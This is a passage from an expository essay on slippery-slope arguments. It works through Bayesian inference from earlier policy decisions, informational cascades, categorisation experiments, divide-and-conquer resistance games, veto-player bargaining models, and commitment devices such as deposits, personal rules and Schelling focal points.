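The voters in the last section knew how much each policy was worth to them. People are often unsure of this, and they can use existing policies as evidence. Volokh calls a slope attitude-altering when adopting A changes people's minds about B. An idealised agent can face such a slope too, since it can foresee later choices without knowing whether a drug is dangerous or a policy works.

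The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* gives the example of someone who wonders whether peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, is dangerous. He is no expert, and becoming one isn't worth his time, but he knows that peyote is illegal. Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, and he thinks Congress is right more often than not, so the ban is some evidence of danger. Volokh calls this reasoning the *is-ought heuristic*, which differs from the *is-ought fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that whatever the law allows must be right.

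It can be hard to tell whether people accept an earlier decision because they trust the judgment behind it or because they are used to it. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the government record, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of Internet use 22 years later, most people on both sides took the ruling for granted and argued about whether the Internet was like the telephone. Either reason could explain this. Volokh also cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when people heard that Congress had already enacted them, but the figures don't show why.

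Volokh conjectures that these slopes are more likely when many people have no strong views, prefer weighing many factors to applying a grand theory, trust the lawmakers, and find the question complicated. Under most of these conditions, a rational person should give more weight to the law.

### How much to infer

Suppose a city council is considering cameras at traffic lights and may later propose them on every street. A resident with the deciding vote on street cameras thinks there is a 40 percent chance that cameras deter offending. She will support street cameras only if she comes to think the chance is above 50 percent. The council has read the results of trials in other cities, which she hasn't seen. It will install traffic cameras with probability 0.8 if cameras deter offending, and 0.3 if they don't.

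If the council installs them, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her a new probability of

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64

She now supports street cameras, though her values haven't changed and she has made no mistake. If the council had decided against traffic cameras, her probability would have fallen to 16 percent. The two decisions were equally likely, and her starting probability of 40 percent is the average of 64 and 16.

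A rational agent, like the homeowner who might find rot, can't expect new information to move its beliefs up or down on average. A small rise can be likely if there is also a small chance of a large fall. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the resident's belief would have an 89 percent chance of rising to 43 percent and an 11 percent chance of falling to 18 percent. But if she expects to end up in favour of street cameras regardless of what the council decides and why, she is predicting habituation rather than learning from the decision.

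If she had read the same trials as the council, she would learn nothing new from its decision. An agent that already knew whether cameras deter offending would assign that claim a probability of 0 or 1, which Bayes' theorem leaves unchanged. A lone planner can't learn from its own earlier decision, since it already knows why it made it, but it can learn from the results. Volokh suggests that people who oppose a broad market in human organs might change their minds after seeing a limited one work well.

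The resident should also ignore a decision that the council would have made anyway. If the council wanted the money from fines and would install traffic cameras with probability 0.8 whether or not they deterred anyone, her estimate that they deter should stay at 40 percent. For this reason, Volokh expects laws that look like favours to special interests to change fewer minds.

Advocates sometimes take a first step in order to change minds. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, a supporter of a total gun ban, who wrote that the only real justification for banning assault weapons was to desensitise the public in preparation for confiscation. Suppose the resident thinks there is an even chance that the council is doing something similar and would install traffic cameras regardless of the evidence. Its decision then raises her probability only to 48 percent, so she still opposes street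 cameras. The tactic therefore becomes less effective as rational voters grow more suspicious of it.

Voters also have to work out the reasoning behind the first decision. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, some people will take a decision to allow traffic cameras to mean that the government may photograph drivers who break the law, and others that it may record everything people do in public. People may also forget the reasons. The 1979 ruling relied partly on the fact that callers knew phone companies kept records of the numbers they dialled, but this point had been largely forgotten by the time of the Internet debate. A rational voter who knows she has forgotten some of the reasons will be less confident that a decision supports the next proposal.

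### Fearing what others will learn

Suppose an opponent of street cameras thinks it only 10 percent likely that cameras deter offending. She then puts the probability that the council will install traffic cameras at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. She therefore expects the council's decision to lower the resident's probability from 40 percent to about 33 percent on average. This illustrates a result that Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020). Under certain conditions, a person expects better information to bring someone else's average belief closer to her own.

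The opponent would still prefer that the resident learn nothing from the council's decision. While the resident thinks there is a 40 percent chance that street cameras deter offending, she is certain to vote against them. Once the council has decided, the opponent sees a 35 percent chance that she will vote for them. Suppose street cameras are worth 1 if they deter offending and −1 if they don't. The resident expects to gain 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14 by following the council's lead, while the opponent expects the same policy to lose 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19. They have the same values and both reason correctly, but they started with different beliefs.

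Volokh notes that some people call desensitisation what others call learning. He suggests that someone who opposes B might still support A if she doubts her own view of B and is fairly confident that whatever persuades the other decision-makers will persuade her too. The opponent doesn't meet the second condition, because traffic cameras would raise her own probability only to 23 percent.

### When everyone follows everyone else

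A legislature's decision can be informative even if no legislator knows more than an ordinary citizen. Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, base this argument on an old result about majority voting. If 101 legislators share the same goal, vote sincerely, and each have an independent 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time.

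Votes stop being independent when people can see how others have decided. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show how much information this can waste. In a policy version of their model, towns decide one after another whether to adopt a measure that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each town has its own study, which is right 60 percent of the time. The town can also see earlier towns' decisions, but not their studies. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

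The first town follows its study. If it adopts the measure, the second town will adopt too if its own study is favourable, and will toss a coin if it isn't. If both adopt, the third town should adopt even if its own study is unfavourable, because the first town's favourable study cancels out the third's and the second town's decision is weak evidence in favour. Since the third town would have adopted either way, the fourth learns nothing from its decision and is in the same position. Every later town therefore adopts too, whatever its own study finds, which is called an *informational cascade*. If the first two towns reject the measure, all the later ones do too. If the first two disagree, the third town follows its own study, as the first did.

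If each study is right with probability *p*, the probability that the towns eventually settle on the right decision is

*p*(1 + *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

With *p* at 0.6, this is 63 percent, so a thousand towns watching one another do barely better than a single town relying on its own study. If just 101 towns pooled their studies and followed the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time.

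Idealised agents can therefore slide into adopting a bad measure everywhere, even though they agree about what would make it good and together have more than enough information to reject it. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because a town that followed its own study would help later towns by revealing what it had found, but would make its own decision worse. Watching others can also combine people's information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

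Cascades are easy to break because so little evidence supports them. An outsider should think the measure 63 percent likely to be good, whether two towns have adopted it or a thousand. If someone published one unfavourable study, no more reliable than a town's own, the next town whose own study was unfavourable would reject the measure. This makes a cascade easier to reverse than a country's loss of its land in slices.

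The same problem affects courts that treat other states' laws as evidence. Volokh mentions that California's supreme court changed its rule on accidents that were partly the victim's fault, relying in part on similar changes by 25 state legislatures. Those changes were strong evidence if each legislature judged the question independently, but not much stronger than the first few alone if most legislatures copied those. Disagreement can therefore make a majority more convincing. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes an article that reaches this conclusion about juries, on the grounds that dissenting votes show the jurors weren't just following one another.

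### Cases near a boundary

People can also use earlier decisions to work out where a category ends. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) argue in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* that this makes some slopes slippery, because admitting one case to a category makes people more willing to admit similar ones.

*The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006) first described the central experiment. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University read that Finland protects areas with unusually many species of large animals. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, while areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. Half the students had to decide whether an area with 179 species should qualify. Of the 15 who had learned that an area with 194 species qualified, 11 said yes, compared with none of the 15 who had instead learned that an area with 218 species qualified.

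The other 30 students rated the slippery-slope argument that protecting the area with 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. The average rating was 4.0 when the area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218.

Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, reports two further experiments. In one, 40 students were asked twice whether the area with 179 species qualified, first after learning that an area with 218 had qualified and again after learning that one with 194 had too. A minority said yes the first time, and half did the second time. Nobody switched from yes to no, which Corner takes as evidence that the students weren't changing their answers merely because he had asked twice. This evidence is fairly weak, since the new information favoured yes.

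In the other experiment, 52 students read about an island that was sorting crimes into those with sentences above and below 20 years. They rated an argument that one kind of assault should get the longer sentence, because a shorter one would lead to a shorter sentence for assault with a gun. The argument scored 5.0 out of 10 for assault with a knife and 2.7 for assault without a weapon. But the students may have found the longer sentence easier to accept for assault with a knife, even though Corner told them to ignore their views about real sentences.

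All of these experiments used small groups of students at one university. *And the next thing you know* (2025) reports that there are still only a few lines of research on the psychology of slippery slopes. One found that who makes the argument also affects how persuasive it is. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) objects to the name, much as LaFollette did, and would keep it for cases where the first step commits someone to the later steps or leaves them unable to oppose those steps rationally.

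#### Were the students biased?

The students' answers about the Finnish areas are close to what a rational person would give. Suppose the government has a fixed cut-off, and every number consistent with its decisions is equally likely. If 149 species is too few and 194 is enough, the cut-off is one of the 45 numbers from 150 to 194. An area with 179 species meets 30 of these, so it has a 67 percent chance of qualifying. If the lowest number known to be enough is 218 instead of 194, the chance is only 43 percent. A government that knew its own cut-off would have nothing to infer from its earlier decisions, so protecting one area wouldn't lead it to protect another.

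A slide can begin if later officials see only the list of earlier decisions. Suppose an official protects the area with 179 species because it has a 67 percent chance of meeting the cut-off. The next official considers an area with 165. If he assumes that his predecessor knew the cut-off, he will think it lies between 150 and 179 and that 165 has a 53 percent chance of being enough, so he will protect this area too. A third official who makes the same assumption will protect an area with 158 species, and the process can continue down to 150.

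If the second official knew that his predecessor had been guessing, he would still think the cut-off could be anywhere from 150 to 194. The area with 165 species would then have only a 36 percent chance of qualifying, and he would refuse. So the slide depends on officials mistaking a guess for new information.

### Small changes and middle options

Some slopes affect people's judgment without giving them any evidence. In one, which Volokh calls *small change tolerance*, people ignore each step because it is small, although they would have resisted the whole series. His example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters wouldn't bother to form an opinion about it, and those who did might keep quiet for fear of looking extreme.

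Volokh thinks some of this apathy is rational. Suppose a legislator must spend effort worth 5 to study a proposal well enough to block it. She should let through a change that would leave her 4 worse off. If twenty such changes each need separate study, she should let them all through, because blocking them would take effort worth 100 to prevent a loss of 80. But if one study would serve for all twenty, ignoring them is a mistake. An idealised agent has unlimited time to think, so it has no reason to ignore even the first change.

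The other tendency is *extremeness aversion*, a preference for the middle option. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a basic or a mid-range camera was the better deal. Half chose the mid-range camera. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the basic one by more than two and a half to one.

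A total ban on handguns may likewise look extreme when the alternatives are no ban and a ban on small, cheap handguns. Once the narrower ban is law, the alternatives may be keeping it or banning all firearms, and the handgun ban becomes the moderate option. But the handgun ban itself has not changed, so a voter with coherent preferences would still rank it the same way against the narrower ban.

### If everyone knew how the first decision was made

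One way to tell inference from bias is to ask whether a first step would still change people's minds if they knew how the decision-makers had reached it and what evidence they had. The resident who had read the results of the council's trials would learn nothing more from its decision to install cameras. Towns that could read each other's studies would have no reason to copy each other, and officials who knew the cut-off would apply it. But a voter who knew exactly how a ban on small handguns came about could still be drawn to the middle option, or be too bored to look at the next small change.

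The test applies only to changes in what people believe or favour. A gun register makes confiscation cheaper however it came about, which gives even fully informed voters a reason to reconsider. Passing the test does not show that an inference was sound. Someone who trusted Congress far too much would also pass, because he would stop relying on its decisions once he had seen all the evidence.

Tena-Sánchez and León (2018), in *Is there an "informative" function of law?*, came close to running this test. They told 505 people that studies disagreed about whether LED lights damage the eyes. Four of their five groups also learned that randomly chosen participants had voted on whether to ban the lights. For two of these groups, the voters had seen a report that settled whether LED lights cause cataracts, and could earn extra money by voting in line with it. For the other two, the voters hadn't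 seen the report and could earn money by predicting what it said.

People who heard nothing about a vote gave an average risk rating of 1.73 on a five-point scale. The average was 1.97 among those who heard that uninformed voters had banned the lights, and 1.98 among those who heard that informed voters had. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but the increase was significant when the researchers combined the two groups. Hearing that voters had decided not to ban the lights had no clear effect.

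A rational reader should have given much more weight to the informed voters, whose decision virtually revealed what the report said. Yet the average answer was only 0.29 points higher when those voters passed a ban than when they rejected one. The participants seem to have reacted slightly to the ban itself and hardly at all to what the voters knew, which looks more like bias than inference. However, the effects were small, and some participants may not have believed the story about the report.

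## Minorities removed one at a time

The landowner and the elite had reason to fear giving power to somebody else, but people can also put themselves at risk by letting a third party lose power. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1 percent each. The government proposes to ban the Taoists. The Zoroastrians have never liked the Taoists, so they go along with it, and they later go along with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains.

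Of every 100 people, 97 remain in politics, and 49 of them are atheists. The atheists are now a majority and can ban the Zoroastrians and the other 47 religions without anyone's help. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the number of atheists hasn't grown.

### Where foresighted religions would stop

Suppose a ban needs more than half of the votes, so it fails if there is a tie. Banned religions can't vote, and each remaining group votes as a bloc, as if its vote would decide the outcome. The atheists want to ban every religion. A religion gains 1 whenever the government bans another religion, and loses 75 if the government bans it.

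| Bans so far | Atheists | Religions left | Votes needed | Religions the atheists need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 2 |
| 1 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 0 |

After two bans, any religion that helped the atheists pass a third would give them the power to ban every remaining religion, including the one that helped. No religion that looks ahead will do that, so the bans stop at two. If the atheists won tied votes, they could pass bans alone after the first two, so the religions would have to stop them after one.

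Foresight doesn't necessarily save the first two victims. After one ban, the religions know that the next will be the last, so all but the target support it. Before the first ban, the Taoists know they are the target, but any of the other 50 religions could be second. Of those 50, 49 will gain 2, and one will gain 1 and then lose 75. Their average gain is (98 + 1 − 75) / 50, or about +0.5, so the 50 let the government ban the Taoists.

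Alexander thinks the religions should have formed a coalition to defend one another's right to exist, perhaps at an ecumenical congress. If they met before the government named a target, each would expect a payoff of (98 + 1 − 75 − 75) / 51 = −1 from the two bans, so all 51 would sign. But once the government named the Taoists, the other 50 would rather break the agreement, which is another commitment problem. The agreement would be self-enforcing only if a banned religion lost more than 99.

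Waiting until the last safe moment is also risky if anyone might make a mistake. Suppose that after two bans, each of the 48 religions not under threat has a 1 percent chance of supporting the third by mistake. The atheists then need only one helper, and the chance that they get at least one is 38 percent. Before the first ban they need two, and at the same error rate the chance of getting them by accident is only 9 percent. A religion that worries about other religions' mistakes therefore has a selfish reason to defend the Taoists.

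### A ruler and two groups

The religions lose nothing by voting against a ban. Resistance is harder to organise if it requires sacrifice and fails unless others join in. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Officials respect limits on their power only if doing so is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would act together against a violation.

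Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on Weingast's game. A ruler can respect two groups, A and B, or rob one or both of them. Each group then decides whether to resist. Resistance costs a group 1 and succeeds only if both resist. Robbing a group costs it 6 but brings in only 3, because half of what the ruler seizes is destroyed. If he robs only A, he gives B 1 of the 3 to keep it quiet. The payoffs below are for the ruler, A and B, in that order:

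| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob only A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs both groups, there are two equilibria: both groups resist, or both give in. A gets 2 by giving in, whatever B does. A gets 7 by resisting if B also resists, but only 1 if B gives in. A should therefore resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will.

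If the ruler robs only A, B gets 9 by giving in and at most 8 by resisting. In a game played once, a selfish B therefore never resists, and A has no reason to resist alone.

Repeating the game can give B a reason to help. Suppose both groups plan to resist every robbery, but if either ever fails to, both will give up and the ruler will rob both of them every year. If the ruler robs A, B compares 7 this year and 8 a year afterwards with 9 this year and 2 a year afterwards. Resisting is better if

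7 + 8δ / (1 − δ) > 9 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever the discount factor δ is above 1/4. The ruler foresees that both groups would resist, so he robs neither.

However, in another equilibrium the ruler robs A every year and neither group ever resists. B is content with 9, and A can't succeed alone. The players' preferences, patience and foresight are the same in both equilibria, so they can't work out from rationality alone which one they will end up in.

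Cason and Mui point out that repetition also helps the ruler. If B resists on A's behalf, the ruler can make B the next victim. B then has to judge whether A would resist on B's behalf in turn, and may not want to take the risk.

### How people play the game

Cason and Mui had students in the United States and Australia play the game for money, with neutral labels in place of words such as "ruler". They compared 378 participants in repeated games with 144 from an earlier experiment who got new partners every round. In some sessions the two groups, each played by one person, could tell each other whether they intended to resist. These messages weren't binding, and the ruler couldn't see them.

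The table leaves out the first 20 rounds. Joint resistance is the share of robberies of a single group that both groups resisted.

| Partners | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages | Rounds with a robbery, no messages | Rounds with a robbery, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
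| Same for a random time, 8 rounds on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Without messages, the rulers robbed someone in at least two-thirds of rounds, even when the same people played together 50 times. Messages reduced robbery in every version, although the evidence was weaker in the eight-round games. An offer to resist from the group that stood to profit mattered most. Joint resistance followed less than 4 percent of the time when only the victim offered to resist, and between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both groups did.

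The rulers soon learned to rob one group at a time. When they tried to rob both groups in the first ten rounds, both resisted 69 percent of the time. After those rounds, more than 95 percent of robberies had a single victim. Rulers also retaliated against resistance. Only the favoured group resisted the first robbery in nine of the games that lasted eight rounds, and in eight of those nine the ruler then switched to robbing that group. When the experimenters shuffled the labels every round so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

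Some participants resisted on a victim's behalf even with new partners every round, when resisting could only cost them money. They presumably cared about the victim or wanted to punish the ruler. An idealised agent can have such preferences too, so their resistance isn't evidence of irrationality. B's message is also informative because B might care about A, whereas a purely selfish B would have no reason to promise resistance.

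Two later experiments suggest that how participants communicate matters more than whether individuals or small groups make the decisions. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when participants could write freely instead of using more restricted messages. When Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a small group that had to reach a decision, rates of robbery and resistance stayed the same.

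### Protecting others to protect oneself

The remaining religions were in danger because the banned ones could no longer vote. Abandoning victims can be just as dangerous when the victims keep their votes. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models players who repeatedly vote on how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. Each division stays in force until they agree on another.

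In one example, five players hold ten units of wealth, divided (1, 2, 3, 4; 0). The fifth player, shown after the semicolon, makes all the proposals and is a veto player, so any change needs his vote and at least two others. Players who would neither gain nor lose vote in favour.

If the players are naive, the fifth player first proposes (1, 2, 0, 0; 7). Players 1 and 2 lose nothing, so they vote for it. He then proposes (0, 0, 0, 0; 10). Players 3 and 4 have nothing left to lose, so they vote for that. He gets everything in two votes because each pair votes for the proposal that takes the other pair's share.

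Foresighted players 1 and 2 reject the first proposal, even if they don't care about players 3 and 4, because they need those players to have something to lose. The fifth player has to settle for less, and the possible outcomes are (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), (2, 2, 2, 0; 4) and (2, 2, 0, 2; 4). In the first, players 1 and 2 gain, player 3 keeps what he had, and player 4 loses everything. Foresight therefore stops the slide only partway down.

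#### Why three equal shares are safe

The fifth player needs two votes from the other four, so any three of them can block him. Suppose the division is (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), and he proposes to take one unit from player 3, making it (3, 3, 2, 0; 2). If that passed, he could next propose (2, 2, 2, 0; 4). Players 3 and 4 would lose nothing and vote for it, so players 1 and 2 would each lose a unit. They foresee this and join player 3 in blocking the first cut.

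The protection works only among players who hold equal amounts. If player 1 had 4 units and players 2 and 3 had 3 each, players 2 and 3 would let the fifth player take player 1's extra unit, because all three would then be equal and safe. In this example, a division is stable only if three of the four players without a veto hold the same amount and the other holds nothing.

#### How a second veto breaks the protection

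Suppose the players have reached (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), and a reform gives player 1 a veto as well. A change still needs three votes, including those of both veto players, so it needs only one more from among players 2, 3 and 4. Player 4 has nothing to lose, so he will supply it. Player 1 used to defend players 2 and 3 because he needed them to defend him, but he can now protect himself with his veto and is free to join in taking their shares.

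Player 1 may end up with 4 units, the fifth player with 3, and players 2, 3 and 4 with 1 each. Players 2 and 3 would then have lost two-thirds of their wealth because of a reform that looked like an extra safeguard. Alternatively, the two veto players may take everything.

Requiring four votes instead of three can do similar damage. Any two players without a veto can then block a change, so players 1 and 2 no longer need player 3. They will accept (3, 3, 0, 0; 4), or (4, 4, 0, 0; 2), which makes them richer. Diermeier and colleagues prove that, unless the rules require unanimity, giving a veto to a player who owns anything always upsets a stable division. This contradicts the common view that more veto players make policy more stable, which is correct if the players vote only once, because each new veto then only adds another person who can block a change.

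### When the protection fails

Fully rational players may also fail to protect one another. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies a committee of one veto player and two other members who divide a fixed sum every round. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other member agree. Otherwise, the previous division stays in force. Unlike the ten units above, the sum can be divided as finely as the members like.

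Nunnari proves that, however patient the members are and whatever they start with, there is an equilibrium in which the veto player gradually gets almost everything. He does it by turning the other two against each other. Once one of them has nothing, he offers that member part of what the other has and takes the rest. The smallest share the poorer member will accept is

δ / (3 − 2δ)

of the richer member's holding. With δ at 0.9, this is three-quarters. Suppose the veto player and A have 50 each, and B has nothing. When the veto player next makes a proposal, he offers B 37.5, leaves A with nothing, and keeps 62.5. The next time, he offers A 28.1, leaves B with nothing, and keeps 71.9. B knows that his turn to lose will come, but 37.5 now is enough to make up for it. A can't stop the deal, because the veto player needs only one of them.

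In this equilibrium, the other members' proposals don't reduce the veto player's share once one of them has nothing. He needs 14 successful proposals to leave the others with less than 1 percent between them. He would need three if δ were 0.5 and 132 if it were 0.99. Patience therefore slows the slide but doesn't stop it, as with the country giving up land to its rival.

The veto player will even accept a smaller share to divide the other two members. If he has 40, they have 40 and 20, and δ is 0.9, he will agree to drop to 25 as long as one of them ends up with nothing, because he can then win that member's vote by offering less.

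#### Patience and the temptation to defect

Nunnari also finds equilibria in which the two weaker members keep a share permanently, provided δ is above 0.68. No such equilibrium exists if δ is below 0.6.

Suppose the two members have *x* each and have been protecting each other. The veto player offers one of them almost 2*x* to help him take the other's share. At worst, she will lose it all the first time someone else makes a proposal. She makes each proposal with probability one-third, so even then the offer is worth almost 2*x* / (1 − δ/3) to her. Keeping *x* forever is worth *x* / (1 − δ). The offer is better whenever δ is below 3/5, so impatient members can always be won over. More patient members may refuse, but only if each trusts the other to refuse as well.

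#### Why the models disagree

Diermeier and colleagues assume that wealth comes in indivisible units and that players are patient enough to wait a year for one more unit. With ten units, this requires δ to be above 11/12. Because the units are indivisible, the veto player can't take less than one, and a theft of that size has serious consequences for the other players. If the units shrink while patience stays the same, he may eventually be able to take everything. The tax cuts in Gieczewski's town also depended on how patience compared with the size of the steps.

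Diermeier and colleagues, however, consider only equilibria in which the order of proposals doesn't affect the outcome. Nunnari shows that without this restriction, the veto player may take everything even if the units are indivisible and the players are extremely patient.

Nunnari instead prefers equilibria in which a small change in the division only slightly affects what each member can expect later. He also requires members to choose consistently between the same proposals. Under these conditions, the veto player ends up with everything if he can ever make proposals, because whatever the current division, he can find one that gives him slightly more and that one of the others will accept. Mutual protection fails because it works only if a small theft has large consequences. The three equal players were safe because taking one unit from any of them would have made the other two lose at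 least a unit each.

Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, instead choose between equilibria by requiring them to be coalition-proof. Roughly, this means that no group of players could all do better by agreeing on a different plan that they would then have reason to keep. Only one equilibrium of the type they study meets this requirement. In it, the two weaker members protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, so the veto player can't always take nearly everything.

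They also find that the veto player can sometimes gain by letting the others make more of the proposals, because this can break up their cooperation. In Nunnari's main equilibrium, by contrast, making fewer proposals only slows the veto player down, and if he can't make any, he never gets more than his original share.

#### Committees in the laboratory

Nunnari tested his predictions on 96 students at the University of California San Diego. Committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth two dollars, in each round. After every round, a die roll determined whether the game continued, with probability 0.75 in half of the sessions and 0.5 in the others. This continuation probability corresponds to δ.

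The veto players' shares rose over time, and faster in the less patient committees. Once a veto player had at least two-thirds of the tokens, he still had at least that share after the next round 97 or 98 percent of the time. Veto players also divided the other two members much as the theory predicts. In the more patient committees, when their proposals passed, they took an average of 17 tokens from the richer member, gave 9 to the poorer one and kept 8. In the less patient committees, they took 21, gave 8 and kept 13.

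But fairly equal divisions lasted longer than predicted. In Nunnari's main equilibrium, a division that gives every member at least a quarter of the tokens would not survive a single round. In the experiment, 80 percent of such divisions survived each round in the patient committees and 55 percent in the impatient ones. At those rates, they would last about five rounds in a patient committee and two in an impatient one.

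Sethi and Verriest report that their model fits the existing experimental data better than earlier models. The difference between the two sets of committees is consistent with mutual protection, since patient members have more to lose by betraying each other. It is less clear why equal divisions lasted at all when δ was 0.5, because members who cared only about tokens should have been easy to buy off. Some members may have liked equality for its own sake or been slow to see what the veto player could offer them.

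## How a line on the slope is held

The three players with equal shares had a natural point at which to refuse to go further. Where a slope has no such point, or has one in the wrong place, people may try to set a limit themselves.

A fence can bind a later chooser who would otherwise want to cross it. Gandhi needs this because his self at 95 wants to go on. A fence can also show several choosers where to resist together, as when the 51 religions needed to agree on which ban to oppose.

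### Deposits and oaths

Foresighted Gandhi stops at 96, although he would prefer 95. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The deposit has to deter Gandhi at 95, who would otherwise take five more pills, stop at 90 and collect another $5 million. It is certain to be enough if Gandhi at 95 values it at more than $5 million, whatever the original Gandhi thinks it is worth. Suppose he deposits the manuscript of his book on non-violence, which he values at $6 million. If five pills reduce his attachment to it by a quarter, he will value it at $4.5 million at 95, and he may let it burn. Cash would be safer, since the pills don't affect how much he likes money.

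The buyer can still outbid a deposit of $6 million, for example by offering $2 million for each of the next five pills. The friend also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Once Gandhi has taken the sixth pill, destroying his possessions won't undo it, and both men might prefer that the friend return them. If Gandhi at 95 expects this, the deposit won't deter him. A friend who cares about keeping his word would solve the problem, as would a court that enforces the contract, but rival countries and ruling elites often have no such court.

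For a foresighted Gandhi, the deposit lets him take only one more pill, so he should pay the friend less than $1 million to hold it. If his selves were naive, a deposit would keep him from sliding to 0, but he wouldn't see the need for one because he would expect to stop at 95 anyway.

With no friend to enforce it, an oath can bind an idealised agent only if the agent minds breaking its word. Gandhi at 95 would have to mind that more than he wants the $5 million. But people sometimes make considerable sacrifices to keep promises to themselves, even when nobody else would know if they broke them.

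### Personal rules

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain such promises as a way to protect one's reputation with oneself. In their model, people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't accurately remember how strong their past cravings felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did, much as Ainslie's recovering alcoholic does.

Suppose a drinker decides each weekend whether to try to stay sober. If he tries, he later faces a craving. Resisting it causes him 4 units of discomfort and brings 6 units of benefit later. With strong willpower (β = 0.7), he would value the benefit at 4.2 and resist. With weak willpower (β = 0.5), he would value it at 3 and give in.

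Now suppose that if he remembers giving in, he will conclude that he is weak and won't even try next weekend, which would leave him another 4 worse off. If he is weak, he compares the discomfort of 4 with half of 6 + 4, which is 5, and he resists after all. This works only if he starts out fairly confident, since otherwise he wouldn't try next weekend even after a success. He also has to think he will probably remember a lapse. If the chance of remembering is λ, he resists when

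0.5 × (6 + 4λ) > 4

which means λ must be above one half. Bénabou and Tirole think this is why people keep diaries of their behaviour and make resolutions on memorable occasions. A solemn oath makes a later breach harder to forget.

One part of Kirby and Guastello's experiment, as Bénabou and Tirole report it, supports the idea that people treat their choices as precedents. The researchers told students who had preferred the smaller, sooner sum that they would face the same choice four more times, but didn't tie the five choices together. A third of the students switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46 percent switched, although the difference was not statistically significant.

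A rule of this kind can also be too strict. On an unusually hard day, a strong-willed person might do better to give in, but he may hold out because he knows he wouldn't later believe his own excuse. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers and workaholics, who treat every small indulgence as a test. Outside controls have a different drawback. Someone who has always been forced to behave well has learned nothing about his own willpower, so he may be less able to rely on personal rules once the controls are gone.

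An idealised agent has no present bias and learns nothing about itself from breaking a rule, so its reputation with itself can't make it keep the rule, but its reputation with other people still might. For example, a neighbour who hopes to get footpaths across several fields has a reason not to widen the first one, because doing so could make the others harder to get.

### A line with nothing behind it

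Several people may each be willing to resist a slide, but only if they expect the others to join in. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes informal experiments on how people coordinate without communicating. In one, players acted as opposing commanders who each drew a boundary on the same map, and their troops would fight unless the two lines matched. Fourteen players on each side drew the line along the river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

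Schelling argues that such a solution has to be conspicuous and usually unique. When people had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 who chose the house could all have met, while the four who chose crossroads all chose different ones.

People will even accept a focal point they dislike. In another game, two players won money only if they picked the same letter. One player had proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. R was worth $2 to the other player, who would have won $5 if both had picked L. Eight of the nine people in that position still chose R. Schelling says the best argument for choosing R is the question "If not R, what then?"

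Suppose a ruler takes away the rights of two groups in small steps, each of which lowers each group's payoff by 0.5. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1, and if both groups resist, the ruler stops for good. If each group expects both to resist the next step, neither will resist this one, because giving way lowers its payoff by only 0.5.

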